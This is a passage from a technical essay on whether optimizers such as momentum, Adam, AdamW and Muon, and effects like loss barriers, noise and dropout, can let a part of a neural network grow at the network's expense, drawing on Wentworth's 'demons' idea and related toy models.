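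Once training includes this initial stage, any remaining loss of performance is hard to detect. Lai and colleagues trained models with 109 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens, and the language-modelling losses with sparse and full attention were nearly identical throughout. The sparse model scored 67.2% against the full-attention model's 67.0% on a broad knowledge test, 66.6% against 67.7% on a reasoning test and 77.7% against 76.2% on grade-school mathematics. DeepSeek also found no substantial decline from its previous model, although it didn't test the stop-gradient separately. The indexer can gain influence in a way that doesn't depend on the task loss, but these results don't suggest that it gains at the model's expense.

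## Momentum, adaptive optimizers and large steps

Even when all parameters share one loss, real optimizers only approximate infinitely small steps against its exact gradient. They take larger steps, carry earlier gradients forward, rescale each parameter's update separately and estimate the gradient from random batches. Any of these can move a parameter in a direction that raises the loss. For a part to gain at the network's expense, the resulting errors would also have to favour that part repeatedly.

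### Long steps

Take the loss L = ½(a + b − 1)² and start from a = b = 0, where both slopes are −1. With a step size of 1.2, each parameter moves up by 1.2:

| What moves | a + b | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.50 |
| Only a, or only b | 1.2 | 0.02 |
| Both | 2.4 | 0.98 |

Either update alone would almost eliminate the loss, but applying both would nearly double it. The first-order formula predicts a fall of 2.4, more than the whole loss, because it ignores curvature, the rate at which the slope changes.

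In a direction with curvature S, a step of size η multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηS. If S is above 2/η, which is 1.67 here, each step leaves the parameters further from the minimum. The curvature is 1 along a or b alone but 2 along the direction in which both grow together, so repeated joint steps diverge. The two parameters have identical roles, and neither gains at the other's expense.

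Neural networks often train close to this limit. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, ran gradient descent on the full training set with a fixed step size η. The largest curvature (the sharpness) tended to rise until it reached about 2/η and then hovered just above it. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods.

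In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) explain why training doesn't diverge. The parameters swing back and forth across the sharpest directions, and these swings push the network towards regions with less curvature. The researchers derive an equation for the smooth path through the middle of the swings, called the central flow. For gradient descent, the loss along this path only falls. The derivation is heuristic, but the equation closely matches their experiments.

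The swings can hold back a useful part. In the loss ½yx² − 0.1y, a larger y lowers the loss directly but also makes the valley in x steeper. If x rests at 0, the slope for y is −0.1 and y grows, but if x swings between −0.5 and 0.5, the slope is ½(0.5)² − 0.1 = 0.025 and y shrinks. So long steps favour parts that keep the loss flat, possibly over parts that would lower it further if the steps were shorter. But the flatter part doesn't cause the swings, and y shrinks because a smaller y lowers the loss at the points that training visits.

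### Momentum

Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running sum in which older gradients count for less. At each step the optimizer multiplies the old sum m by β, often 0.9, adds the new gradient and moves the parameters by −ηm. On the loss ½x², starting from x = 1 with a step size of 0.1, this gives:

| Update | x | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.486 | 0.118 |
| 5 | −0.029 | 0.0004 |
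| 6 | −0.257 | 0.033 |
| 9 | −0.604 | 0.182 |
| 10 | −0.589 | 0.173 |

By the fifth update, x has just passed the minimum, and the slope there points back toward it. The sixth update still carries x further away, because the sum consists mostly of earlier gradients. A gradient's weight in the sum falls to 35% after 10 steps, 10% after 22 and 1% after 44.

This gives training a memory, which gradient descent lacks according to Conjecture's list of properties. As a result, a part can keep growing after it has become harmful. If a part's slope has been steady for a long time and then reverses while keeping its size, the part grows for six more steps before it starts to shrink. Its total growth over those six steps equals about 2.4 of its former steps.

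The extra growth is temporary, and in continuous time one can prove a limit on the damage. Let the parameters move at the rate −m, while m moves towards the current gradient g at the rate c(g − m). Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious Weight Decay*, analyse several optimizers by finding a quantity that never rises during training. If one removes the weight decay from their formula for momentum, the quantity is

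H = cL + ½|m|².

The second term acts like kinetic energy. Let g_P and m_P be the entries that belong to part P. The part's movement changes cL at the rate −c g_P · m_P, and its own energy changes at the rate c g_P · m_P − c|m_P|². So whenever the part's movement raises cL, its energy falls by at least as much. If training starts with m = 0, a part can build up energy only by lowering the loss, so its total contribution to the loss is never positive. This is weaker than the guarantee for single steps, but it still applies to every part.

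The proof requires exact gradients and small steps. Lan and colleagues trained networks with neither, and found whole layers whose movements raised the loss on balance over training. They suspected a phase lag, in which a layer's corrections arrive too late because the rest of the network is oscillating. But a layer whose movements raise the loss isn't necessarily gaining influence, and their measure doesn't track influence.

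For small steps, momentum also comes close to following a single function. Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss*, replace each past position in the update with the current one and add a correction for the difference. On the full training set, momentum then behaves approximately like plain gradient descent with step size η/(1 − β) on the modified loss

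L + ηβ/(2(1 − β)²) × |∇L|².

The approximation is close in the one-dimensional example. With a step size of 0.001 and β = 0.9, momentum on ½x² eventually shrinks x by 1.11% per step. Plain gradient descent with ten times the step size shrinks x by 1.00% per step on the original loss and 1.09% on the modified one.

The added term penalises large gradients. Both the term and its gradient are zero wherever the gradient of the original loss is zero, so every stationary point of that loss is still a stationary point. Momentum can therefore lead training to a different minimum, but it doesn't make a part grow beyond the size that is best for the loss, whereas a penalty on the weights can shrink a part below that size.

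### Rescaling each parameter

Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its slope g and one of the squared slope:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − ηm/(√v + ε)

ε is the small constant in the denominator, and the formula leaves out a correction for the first few steps. If a slope is steady, m equals g and √v equals |g|, so the parameter moves by about η per step. A parameter with a slope of −0.001 moves as fast as one with a slope of −1. Compared with plain gradient descent, this greatly favors parts that have little effect on the loss.

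The advantage doesn't have to raise the network's final loss. If the loss is again ½(a + b − 1)², but the steps are small and b learns three times as fast as a, the pushes are −(a + b − 1) on a and −3(a + b − 1) on b. Their cross-derivatives are −1 and −3, so the update is not the gradient of any single function. As in the earlier two-choice example, each parameter still moves down its own slope and the loss keeps falling. If both parameters start at zero, training ends at a = 0.25 and b = 0.75, whereas with equal rates both would end at 0.5. The faster parameter gets three times the influence of the slower one, but the final loss is zero in both cases.

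Decoupled weight decay makes the rates matter for the resting point too. If parameter θᵢ has a fixed rate dᵢ, the push on it is −dᵢ × (slope of L) − λθᵢ. This equals dᵢ times the downhill slope of

L + (λ/2)(θ₁²/d₁ + θ₂²/d₂ + …).

A parameter with a higher learning rate thus has a weaker penalty. Sager and colleagues manipulated this ratio of gradient to decay. As long as the rates are fixed, all the updates still come from one function. Adam changes each parameter's rate according to its recent gradients, so the formula describes Adam only while the rates are roughly constant.

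### Random batches and clipping

Batch noise averages out under plain gradient descent, but it may not when an optimizer treats large and small slopes differently.

Let s be the strength of some part of the network. On nine training examples in ten, the slope of the loss with respect to s is −1, so the part helps a little. On the tenth the slope is +10, so the part does a lot of damage. The average slope is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = +0.1, so the network would be better off if the part shrank. Plain gradient descent on one random example at a time shrinks the part on average, but an optimizer that uses only the sign of the slope makes it grow on nine steps out of ten.

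Adam without averaging (β₁ = β₂ = 0) is such an optimizer. With averaging, the outcome depends on how much a single large slope raises v. At β₂ = 0.999, it hardly changes v, and the average update has the right sign. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026) lists β₂ = 0.95 among the values common in recent large-model training. At that value, the large slope raises v by almost half, so it counts for less in the updates that follow. With β₁ = 0.9, the part still grows slightly on average.

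Gradient clipping can have the same effect. When the gradient's length |g| exceeds a limit C, clipping multiplies the gradient by C/|g|. Every component shrinks by the same factor, so clipping favours no part within a single step. Over many steps, however, batches with long gradients count for less than they would without clipping. If s is the only parameter, any limit below 9 makes the average update grow the part instead of shrinking it.

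This example passes the test for selfish parts. The part grows, the average loss rises, and the unequal treatment of slopes explains both. But the effect depends on a very lopsided distribution of slopes, which larger batches even out. With 100 examples per batch, the slope has the right sign in about 55% of batches, and its size no longer varies so unevenly. Large language models train on batches of many thousands of tokens or more, which should make the effect rare, except perhaps for parts that matter only on very unusual text. The part also can't create the lopsided distribution, and it benefits from a bias that already exists in the optimizer.

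Batch noise has a milder influence through momentum. In their 2026 paper, Cattaneo and Shigida average over all possible orders of the training examples and find one more term in the modified loss:

ηβ/(2(1 − β)(1 + β)) × (variance of the gradient between examples)/(batch size).

Unlike the penalty on steep slopes, this term can have a nonzero gradient where the gradient of L is zero, so it can change where training settles. It favours parts on which the training examples agree, and slightly raises training loss. This increase is like the one caused by weight decay, because the term is part of a single function that all the parameters descend on average.

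### What Adam and AdamW minimise

With coupled decay and no noise, Adam settles where plain gradient descent would. It isn't obvious, though, that AdamW minimises anything. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) gives a partial answer for training that uses the full dataset at every step. If β₁ is no larger than β₂, and the learning rate never increases but has an infinite sum over all steps, then any point AdamW converges to satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising L with every parameter kept between −1/λ and 1/λ.

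The reason is that Adam's rescaled update and the weight decay must cancel where a parameter comes to rest. If the slope is steady and nonzero, the update has size 1 and the decay has size λ|θ|, so they cancel only at |θ| = 1/λ. A parameter that rests inside these limits must have zero slope.

The earlier network whose output equals b, with a task loss of (b − 3)², shows how this differs from an ordinary penalty:

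| Decay strength λ | Gradient descent on loss plus penalty | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | b = 2.61, task loss 0.15 | b = 3, task loss 0 |
| 0.5 | b = 2.40, task loss 0.36 | b = 2, task loss 1 |

At λ = 0.3, the best value, 3, is within AdamW's limit of 3.33, so the decay doesn't change where b ends up. At λ = 0.5, the limit is 2, and b stops there. In the idealised version of AdamW, unlike with an ordinary penalty, any steady benefit makes a parameter grow until it reaches its limit. Parts that help only slightly can therefore become much larger, but a harmful part still shrinks.

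Xie and Li showed where AdamW ends up if it converges, but they did not show that it converges. According to Chen and colleagues, there is no convergence guarantee because nobody has found a Lyapunov function for AdamW, which is a quantity that has a lower bound and never rises during training. H is such a quantity for momentum. Chen and colleagues do find one for Adam when they change the decay so that it applies to a parameter only if the optimizer's update is also moving that parameter towards zero. For ordinary AdamW, the shared-loss argument currently has no proven replacement that covers the whole of training.

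Adam's memory also changes the effective loss, in the opposite direction from momentum's. In Cattaneo and Shigida's approximation for AdamW without decay, the added term is

η(β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂)) × (the sum of the absolute slopes).

With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the bracket is 9 − 999 = −990, so the memory biases training toward steep regions. With β₂ = 0.95, it is only −10. This applies to training on the full dataset. In a later analysis, they find that noise from small batches can reverse the effect of raising β₂.

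Over much longer training, noise can even move Adam towards flat regions. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) studies networks that have already reached a connected set of minima and drift along it. When the noise comes from random errors in the training labels, plain stochastic gradient descent drifts towards minima where the sum of the curvatures along the individual parameters is small, while Adam drifts towards minima where the sum of the square roots of those curvatures is small. For example, if one minimum has curvatures 9 and 0 and another has 4 and 4, gradient descent favours the second, because its sum is 8 rather than 9, and Adam favours the first, because its sum of square roots is 3 rather than 4.

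Adam's measure favours solutions that rely on few parameters. In experiments where the correct solution had few nonzero entries, Adam recovered it from less data than gradient descent needed. Adam had no such advantage in factorising matrices, where the correct solution was simple in a different way. The choice of optimizer affects which parts a network ends up using. Since all these solutions have the same minimal training loss, a part favoured by one optimizer can worsen the network's performance only on data outside the training set.

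*Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) shows that for Adam the choice can also depend on the history of a single run. The result concerns classifiers that already get every training example right. The loss can then keep falling as the weights grow without limit, and the important thing is the direction in which the weight vector grows. Gradient descent is known to favour directions with a large margin, which is the right answer's smallest lead on any training example when the weight vector has length 1. Adam might be expected to maximise a margin too, with length measured differently.

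In a companion paper, *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) prove that the relevant measure is the size of the largest weight if the learning rate decreases fast enough and the direction of the weights converges. For a four-layer network, the learning rate must fall faster than t^(−3/4), where t is the training time.

Gronich and Vardi prove that, for networks whose layers only multiply and add, no single measure works for all runs if the learning rate stays constant or falls more slowly than t^(−1/4). With one neuron per layer, the only function that describes every run is a constant, which is uninformative. For wider networks, the proof rules out only convex functions, which include the square of any norm.

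The slopes shrink so quickly that Adam's average of squared slopes consists mainly of older, larger values, and this average fades at the same rate for every parameter. The ratios between the parameters' learning rates therefore settle at values that depend on the run. From then on, Adam behaves like gradient descent with fixed, unequal rates, and each run maximises a margin weighted in its own way.

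A parameter can thus keep an advantage from its earlier gradients. But once the ratios have settled, the updates again come from a single function, as in the example where b learned three times as fast as a. We can infer little about conflict within any one run from the lack of a description common to all runs.

### Muon and dead neurons

Muon is a newer optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a unit, and developers have used it to train large language models. For each matrix, it keeps a running average M of the gradients, as momentum does. M can be written as UΣVᵀ, a sum of simple patterns whose strengths are the entries of Σ. Muon moves the weights against UVᵀ, which contains the same patterns at equal strength.

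This can move a single weight the wrong way. Let a layer have two neurons and two inputs, with one row of gradients per neuron:

| | Gradient | Muon's UVᵀ |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 3, 1 | 0.97, −0.24 |
| Neuron 2 | 2, 1 | 0.24, 0.97 |

The second weight of neuron 1 has a slope of +1, so it should fall, but Muon raises it. Each neuron's row as a whole still lowers the loss, since multiplying matching entries and adding gives 2.67 for neuron 1 and 1.46 for neuron 2. This always holds when M is the exact gradient, because the rows' contributions are the diagonal entries of UΣUᵀ, which can't be negative. The shared-loss guarantee therefore holds for each neuron's incoming weights, but not for every part one could define.

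Muon can still give some neurons smaller updates than others. In a layer with more neurons than inputs, the squared lengths of the rows of UVᵀ normally add up to the number of inputs, so if some neurons get less, others get more. For example, gradient rows of (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) give Muon rows with lengths of 0.995, 0.995, 0.0995 and 0.0995. Muon keeps the tenfold difference, which Adam would remove if the slopes were steady. In a layer with as many neurons as inputs, all the rows would have length 1.

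Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aurora* that the difference can reinforce itself. A neuron with small gradients gets small updates and contributes little to the output. They suspect that its outgoing weights then receive small gradients as well. In the models they trained with Muon, the neurons split into two groups, one with updates of ordinary size and the other with almost none.

They also looked for dead neurons in two published models trained with Muon. They counted a neuron as dead if its share of the update was below 1% of the average in both of its input matrices and its activity was below 5% of the typical level in its layer. In Rnj-1, a model with 8.3 billion parameters, about 5,630 of 524,288 neurons were dead, nearly all of them in the first ten layers. In Laguna-XS.2, about 2,340 of the 8,192 neurons in the first layer were dead, or 28%. Its later layers consist of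 small experts with fewer neurons than inputs, where Muon should treat neurons evenly, and those neurons were well used. Almost all the dead neurons were dead on every kind of text tested, including code and mathematics.

Dewulf and colleagues call this check preliminary. They didn't have the models' training histories, and a neuron can also have small gradients because it has finished learning. The check also requires low activity, which makes that explanation less likely. They also propose a competing optimizer, Aurora, which gives all neurons in such layers updates of equal length.

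The cost of the dead neurons is uncertain. A simpler correction, which rescales the rows after Muon's usual computation, also eliminated them. These are the average scores on eight language tests:

| Optimizer | 340 million parameters | 1.1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 45.6 | 56.0 |
| Muon with rescaled rows | 45.8 | 55.5 |
| Aurora | 46.4 | 57.2 |

In the larger model, the simple correction scored below ordinary Muon. Nearly all of Aurora's gain there came from one test, where it scored 38.8 to Muon's 29.7. In the smaller model, however, the simple correction lowered the loss on held-out text, which is some evidence that the idle neurons had been a waste.

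Training with Muon resembles the competition among a mouse's sperm more than training with Adam does, because the neurons in a layer share a fixed total of updates. But a neuron gets a large share when its weights have large slopes, which is when changing them lowers the loss most. The surviving neurons gain from the others' decline, but there is no sign that they cause it by making the network worse.

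## Whether loss barriers can shelter a costly circuit

A harmful part can persist even if the optimizer follows the gradient exactly, because the gradient reflects only how the loss changes near the current parameters. If slightly weakening a part raises the loss, gradient descent won't weaken it, even when removing it altogether would lower the loss.

### A costly part behind a barrier

The function L(u) = (u² − 1)² + 0.3u has two minima separated by a barrier. The loss is about 0.29 at the worse minimum, near u = 0.96, and about −0.31 at the better one, near u = −1.04. (Adding a constant would make the loss positive without changing any slope.) L can represent the loss of a network with a costly part if u = 2g − 1.04, where g is the part's gate. The part is fully present (g = 1) at the worse minimum and absent (g = 0) at the better one.

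| Gate | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 0.56 | 1.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 0 | −0.31 |

Between g = 1 and ablation at g = 0, a loss barrier rises about 0.72 above the starting loss. One would have to turn the part down by more than three quarters before the loss fell below its starting value. The part raises the network's loss as it stands, since ablating it lowers the loss with no other change. But the slope at g = 1 is almost zero, so gradient descent neither grows nor shrinks the part.

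Such a part could have grown while it was useful and become harmful later, as the rest of the network changed. Evolution has left similar flaws in animals. In giraffes, a nerve to the larynx detours by several metres because it loops around an artery near the heart, and no small mutation reroutes it. The detour is wasteful, but it doesn't benefit the nerve.

The example leaves out most of what a real network could do, because it has only one parameter. Add a second parameter v, so that the loss becomes

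L(u, v) = (u² + v² − 1)² + 0.3u.

At v = 0 this is the same function as before. When v can change, the low region forms a ring, and the loss falls steadily along it from the worse point to the better one. The worse point is now a saddle, where every slope is zero but the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Starting from v = 0.01 with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent gets halfway to the better point in about 170 steps. A part is sheltered only if the loss doesn't fall in any direction, and each extra parameter adds a direction in which it might fall. This suggests, but does not prove, that large networks have fewer traps.

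### Parts that receive no gradient

A part can also persist because the loss is flat. If a ReLU neuron's weighted sum is negative for every training example, the neuron always outputs zero. Small changes to its incoming weights leave the output at zero, and its outgoing weights multiply zero, so none of these weights has a slope. The neuron may still become active on other inputs and do damage there. (Actions that a network never tries raise a similar problem in reinforcement learning.)

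*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2025) proves that gradient descent usually misses the lowest possible loss in large ReLU networks. Random starting values leave some neurons in the first hidden layer inactive over the whole range of inputs, and training never activates them. Having at least three such neurons raises the lowest loss the network can approach. The probability of missing the optimum therefore tends to 1 as the network grows. The result also covers momentum, Adam and several other optimizers.

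Suppose a neuron has one input between 0 and 1, and its weight and bias are drawn from the same normal distribution centred on zero. The probability that it is inactive for every value of that input is 37.5%. The chance of at least three such neurons is 79% in a layer of ten and 99% in a layer of twenty. But with 100 inputs, each ranging from 0 to 1, the probability for a single neuron is below one in a billion billion, so the network would have to be impractically wide for this argument to apply. Real data don't fill the whole range, however, so a neuron could be inactive on all the training examples much more often.

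The theorem also assumes that no setting of the parameters fits the data perfectly, which excludes many networks that people train in practice. *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Do, Jentzen and Riekert, 2025) proves a related result for the expected error on new data. The probability that training misses the optimum is above zero in any fully connected network and approaches 1 in very deep ones. Neither paper establishes how far from the optimum training ends, and Do, Hannibal and Jentzen stress that the remaining difference may be small.

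*Convergence of Adam in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that Adam finds a global minimum from any starting point, but only under four conditions. One is that paths with almost no barrier connect the minima, so the proof doesn't show that Adam can get past high barriers. If this proof and the one by Do, Hannibal and Jentzen are both correct, at least one of the four conditions must usually fail in the networks their theorem covers.

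Inactive neurons don't affect the network's output on the training data, and they don't start to as training continues. The network loses capacity, as with the dead neurons in models trained with Muon.

### Wentworth's demons

In these examples, nothing favours a part for being hard to remove. John Wentworth (2020), in *Demons in Imperfect Search*, argues that a search process could come to favour obstacles that steer it. He imagines a ball rolling down a bumpy surface with some random jolts. Sometimes two bumps push the ball in different directions, and it ends up rolling alongside the one that pushes more effectively. Over a long descent, the ball would spend more and more time beside the bumps that control its path best. It might end up in a narrow, winding valley with high walls and almost no slope, even though much lower ground lies nearby.

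Wentworth calls such self-reinforcing obstacles demons and gives three examples from outside computing. Some early molecules altered the energy barriers between chemical states in ways that produced more of themselves, which eventually led to life. Some genes bias their own transmission. Some managers act to make themselves look good, including by changing how the company judges managers. These examples don't establish that gradient descent could produce a demon, because molecules and genes multiply and managers can plan, while a ball on a fixed surface does neither.

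A reader asked how a demon differs from an ordinary local minimum. Wentworth replied that a demon arises from competition between bumps. There is no selection if a ball falls into the first pit it meets. Selection also requires that a bump which steers the ball now tends to keep steering it later. He expected no demons on a surface of unrelated random bumps, and said he didn't know which measurable properties of a landscape would produce them.

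A comment on the Alignment Newsletter's summary of Wentworth's post describes a simpler kind of selection, in which training is more likely to end at a minimum if many starting points lead to it. This favours minima with wide basins, but not minima with higher loss. Another reader of the post noted that a computer search can always restart from an earlier checkpoint, so at worst it wastes time, while an organism loses resources that may make its attacker stronger.

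### Tessellating Hills

In 2020 a pseudonymous author, DaemonicSigil, built a small model of Wentworth's idea called Tessellating Hills. The loss depends on a main coordinate x₀ and 16 side coordinates:

L = −x₀ + ε(x₁S₁ + x₂S₂ + … + x₁₆S₁₆).

The term −x₀ makes the loss fall as x₀ increases. Each S is a repeating pattern of hills made of five random waves. The loss multiplies each pattern by its own side coordinate, so the pattern gets steeper as that coordinate moves away from zero. All coordinates start at zero and ε is only 0.0025, so the hills barely matter at first. Every step combines a downhill move of length 0.2 with random noise of about the same length. Over many steps, the noise mostly cancels out and the downhill moves add up.

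For about the first 2,500 steps of the run, x₀ rose steadily while the side coordinates wandered. Then some of the side coordinates began to grow rapidly because the hills turned part of the motion along x₀ into sideways motion, which made the hills steeper still. From about step 4,000, the search was stuck in a valley.

A simpler loss with one side coordinate shows how the feedback works:

L = −x + εy sin(x + y).

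The ripples cross the x direction diagonally. Under gradient flow, x initially rises at a rate of about 1, while y rises and falls with each ripple. The rises and falls don't quite cancel, so for small ε, y falls at an average rate of about ε²(1 + y²). The further y gets from zero, the steeper the ripples become and the faster y moves. With ε = 0.1, the ripples are steep enough after about twenty cycles to trap the path in one diagonal groove, and x then advances at a rate of only about 0.55.

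If the ripples instead run straight across the path, so that the loss is −x + εy sin(x), the average drift is zero and the feedback disappears. So the drift depends on the slant of the ripples. It doesn't depend on competition, because there is only one set of ripples.

After the model was published, one reader reproduced the effect with a single side coordinate. DaemonicSigil worried at first that the model might not involve selection, but was reassured to find random seeds for which the effect didn't appear. The reader answered that in one such case the ridges ran exactly at right angles to x₀, and that progress slowed there too after about 15,000 steps. Perhaps the search gets stuck on the first slanted ridge it meets. The one-ripple calculation supports this reading. With straight ripples, random noise could still carry y far enough from zero for the ripples to block the path, which may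 explain the late slowdown.

Another reader suspected that the fixed step length mattered. When every step has the same length, steep slopes along the side coordinates take up most of it and leave little movement along x₀. In ordinary gradient descent, movement along x₀ depends only on the slope in that direction. Someone also ran the model with 1,000 side coordinates for 10,000 steps, and it seemed to be heading for a minimum. But nobody had adjusted the settings for the larger model, so the run is weak evidence about whether extra dimensions provide a way out.

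DaemonicSigil agreed that the model is contrived and said it gives little information about how common demons are. The loss multiplies each pattern of hills by a coordinate, so the feedback is built in. The shared-loss argument still holds, because all 17 coordinates follow the slopes of one function. The loss stops falling long before it has to, but the growing coordinates don't make it rise.

### Runaway tails

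Ryan Kidd (2022), in *Is Fisherian runaway gradient hacking?*, compares this kind of feedback with the biologist Ronald Fisher's explanation of extravagant ornaments. Peahens may first have preferred large tails because healthy males tended to have them, or the preference may have arisen by chance. Once the preference is common, males with large tails have more offspring, and females who choose them have sons that attract more mates. The preference and the tails therefore reinforce each other. Tails can evolve well past the best size for survival, until the added danger and energy use outweigh the mating advantage.

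Kidd answers no to the question in his title, because no agent directs the process. But he takes the process as evidence that a local search can amplify a harmful trait without planning. He also points out that gradient descent has no population, and doubts that it traps models in minima as harmful as a peacock's tail.

A part of a network that produces a signal and the weights that read it can reinforce each other's growth, as a and b did in the earlier example of a part with strength ab. But this continues only while a stronger signal lowers the loss. Peahens' preferences give males with large tails an advantage that doesn't depend on survival, whereas the reading weights have no such separate source of growth unless developers add one, such as an auxiliary loss that reaches only the later layer.

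### Barriers between trained networks

Researchers usually look for barriers by comparing two trained networks, A and B, with about the same loss. They mix the weights in every proportion λ and measure how much worse the mixture gets. *BUMP* (2026) gives the standard definition:

barrier = max over λ of L((1 − λ)A + λB) − ½(L(A) + L(B)).

This covers only the straight line between A and B. By 2018, researchers had found curved paths of nearly constant loss or error between image classifiers trained from different starting values. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) explains that the straight line between such networks usually has a high barrier, unless they shared the early part of their training or someone has aligned their weights.

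Aligning neurons matters because many parameter settings can produce the same function. For example, a network that adds the outputs of two ReLU neurons with incoming weights of 1 and −1 computes the absolute value of its input. Swapping the neurons changes the weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the function the same. Halfway between these two settings, both weights are zero and the network outputs zero for every input. This creates a loss barrier between the two networks, even though neither contains a part that worsens its performance.

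Much of the barrier between large language models seems to be of this kind. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, compared separately trained versions of the same Pythia model. They reordered attention heads and neurons, rotated internal signals, and made other changes that leave each model's function intact. These were the barriers on Wikipedia text:

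| Preparation | 160 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 | 4.60 |
| Changes chosen to make the weights similar | 6.04 | 4.75 |
| Changes also trained to lower the barrier | 0.18 | 0.23 |

A barrier of 4.60 multiplies perplexity by about 100 at the worst point, while a barrier of 0.23 multiplies it by about 1.26. Two versions of OLMo-7B still had a much higher barrier after the same treatment. The models may differ in a deeper way, or the procedure may have failed to find a good alignment. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) also reports low barriers for models made of many experts, once their experts are matched.

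Some barriers are unrelated to the order of the neurons. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) proves that two optimizers can lead networks of limited width to sets of solutions separated by a barrier. But both sets have zero training loss, so the barrier doesn't keep either network at a higher training loss than the other.

Most research on loss barriers compares equally good networks, and we can't tell from a barrier between them whether either contains a part it would do better without. To find a part sheltered by a barrier, researchers would first need to find one whose removal, followed by retraining, gives a better network. They would then need to check that no path of falling loss leads from the intact network to the better one. Ablation studies have found parts whose removal improves performance, but ablation alone doesn't test for a barrier.

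### When noise acts as a barrier

Training may not follow a low-loss path even where one exists. In the example with u, the curvature is about 7.1 at the worse minimum and 8.9 at the better one. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.25 can therefore settle at the worse minimum but not at the better one, where the step size would have to be below about 0.23.

Noise from random batches can push a network towards flatter regions, much as the swings caused by long steps do. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) illustrate this in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* with the loss ½g(y)x². Noise keeps x moving around zero, which pushes y towards flatter regions, where g(y) is smaller. On average, y moves as though its loss contained a term proportional to T ln g(y), where T is the strength of the noise. The researchers call this push entropic because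 it disappears without noise.

Researchers trained small image classifiers from different starting values and built curved low-loss paths between them. The curvature of the loss rose along each path and fell again near the far end. They then placed a network partway along a path and trained it, moving it back to the nearest point on the path after every 15 steps. The network drifted towards the nearer end, although the training loss was slightly higher there. Smaller batches and larger learning rates made it drift faster.

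Here the loss rises systematically during training, which plain gradient descent with small steps doesn't allow. Noise can thus keep a network at a solution with a somewhat higher loss than its neighbours. But the experiment doesn't identify a part that gains, and in the toy loss the noise acts like an extra term in a function that all the parameters share. The setup was also artificial, since ordinary training moved the networks off the path in other directions. Di Carlo and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that these barriers may even be useful by keeping networks away from solutions that fit the training data but fail on new data.

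### Early choices that last

If training often ends up behind barriers, small differences early on should affect the final network. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, copied an image classifier at some point in its training and trained both copies to the end on differently ordered data. When they made the copies at the very start, mixing the two final networks usually gave no better than random guesses. Only a small network for handwritten digits avoided this. Copies made later ended up with no significant barrier between them:

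| Network | Training completed before copies stayed connected |
|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | 20% |

The later copies also had less time to drift apart, but for VGG-16 and ResNet-20 the results were the same when Frankle and colleagues trained every copy for a full-length run.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all randomness by giving both copies the same data in the same order, and changed one copy slightly. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to produce a barrier between the final networks, but the same change later was not. Pretrained networks were far more stable, so different fine-tuned versions of one model often stay connected. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) relies on this when it mixes a language model that answers directly with one that reasons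 at length.

Barriers may matter more for performance on data outside the training set. Kwok and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning the same language model with different random noise led to separate low-loss regions, and Di Carlo and colleagues cite evidence that networks in the same region tend to generalise alike. A barrier could therefore keep one network relying on a shortcut while other runs reach a better solution. But if both solutions fit the training data equally well, gradient descent does not push the network away from the shortcut, with or without a barrier.

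None of these experiments shows that training selects for barriers that shelter a circuit. Accidental barriers would also make the effects of early training last, because a valley generally becomes harder to leave as training descends into it. Wentworth's argument specifically requires barriers that grow along the training path because they steered it earlier. If such barriers formed, one would expect networks to become steadily harder to dislodge, but Kwok and colleagues found that more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable during fine-tuning. This is only weak evidence against demons, because fine-tuning uses a different loss and therefore has a different loss landscape.

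## Dropout and the comparison with sexual reproduction

A part can be hard to remove because other parts have come to depend on it. Dropout discourages this dependence by switching off random neurons during training. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced the method and noted its similarity to a theory of why organisms reproduce sexually. If reshuffling genes also limits selfish genes, dropout might similarly limit selfish parts of a network.

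### How dropout works

Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, describe the full procedure. For every training example:

- Each neuron stays in the network with probability p, independently of the others. The rest output zero. A typical p is 0.5 for neurons between the input and the output, and 0.8 for the inputs themselves.
- The thinned network computes its output, and backpropagation computes the slopes. The weights of the missing neurons get slopes of zero.
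- The optimizer averages the slopes over a batch of examples, each with its own random selection of neurons, and updates the weights.

After training, the network uses all its neurons, with their outgoing weights multiplied by p. This keeps the average signal to the next layer the same as during training.

A network with n neurons contains 2ⁿ possible thinned networks, all sharing the same weights. Even 20 neurons give more than a million, so training never samples most of a large network's thinned networks.

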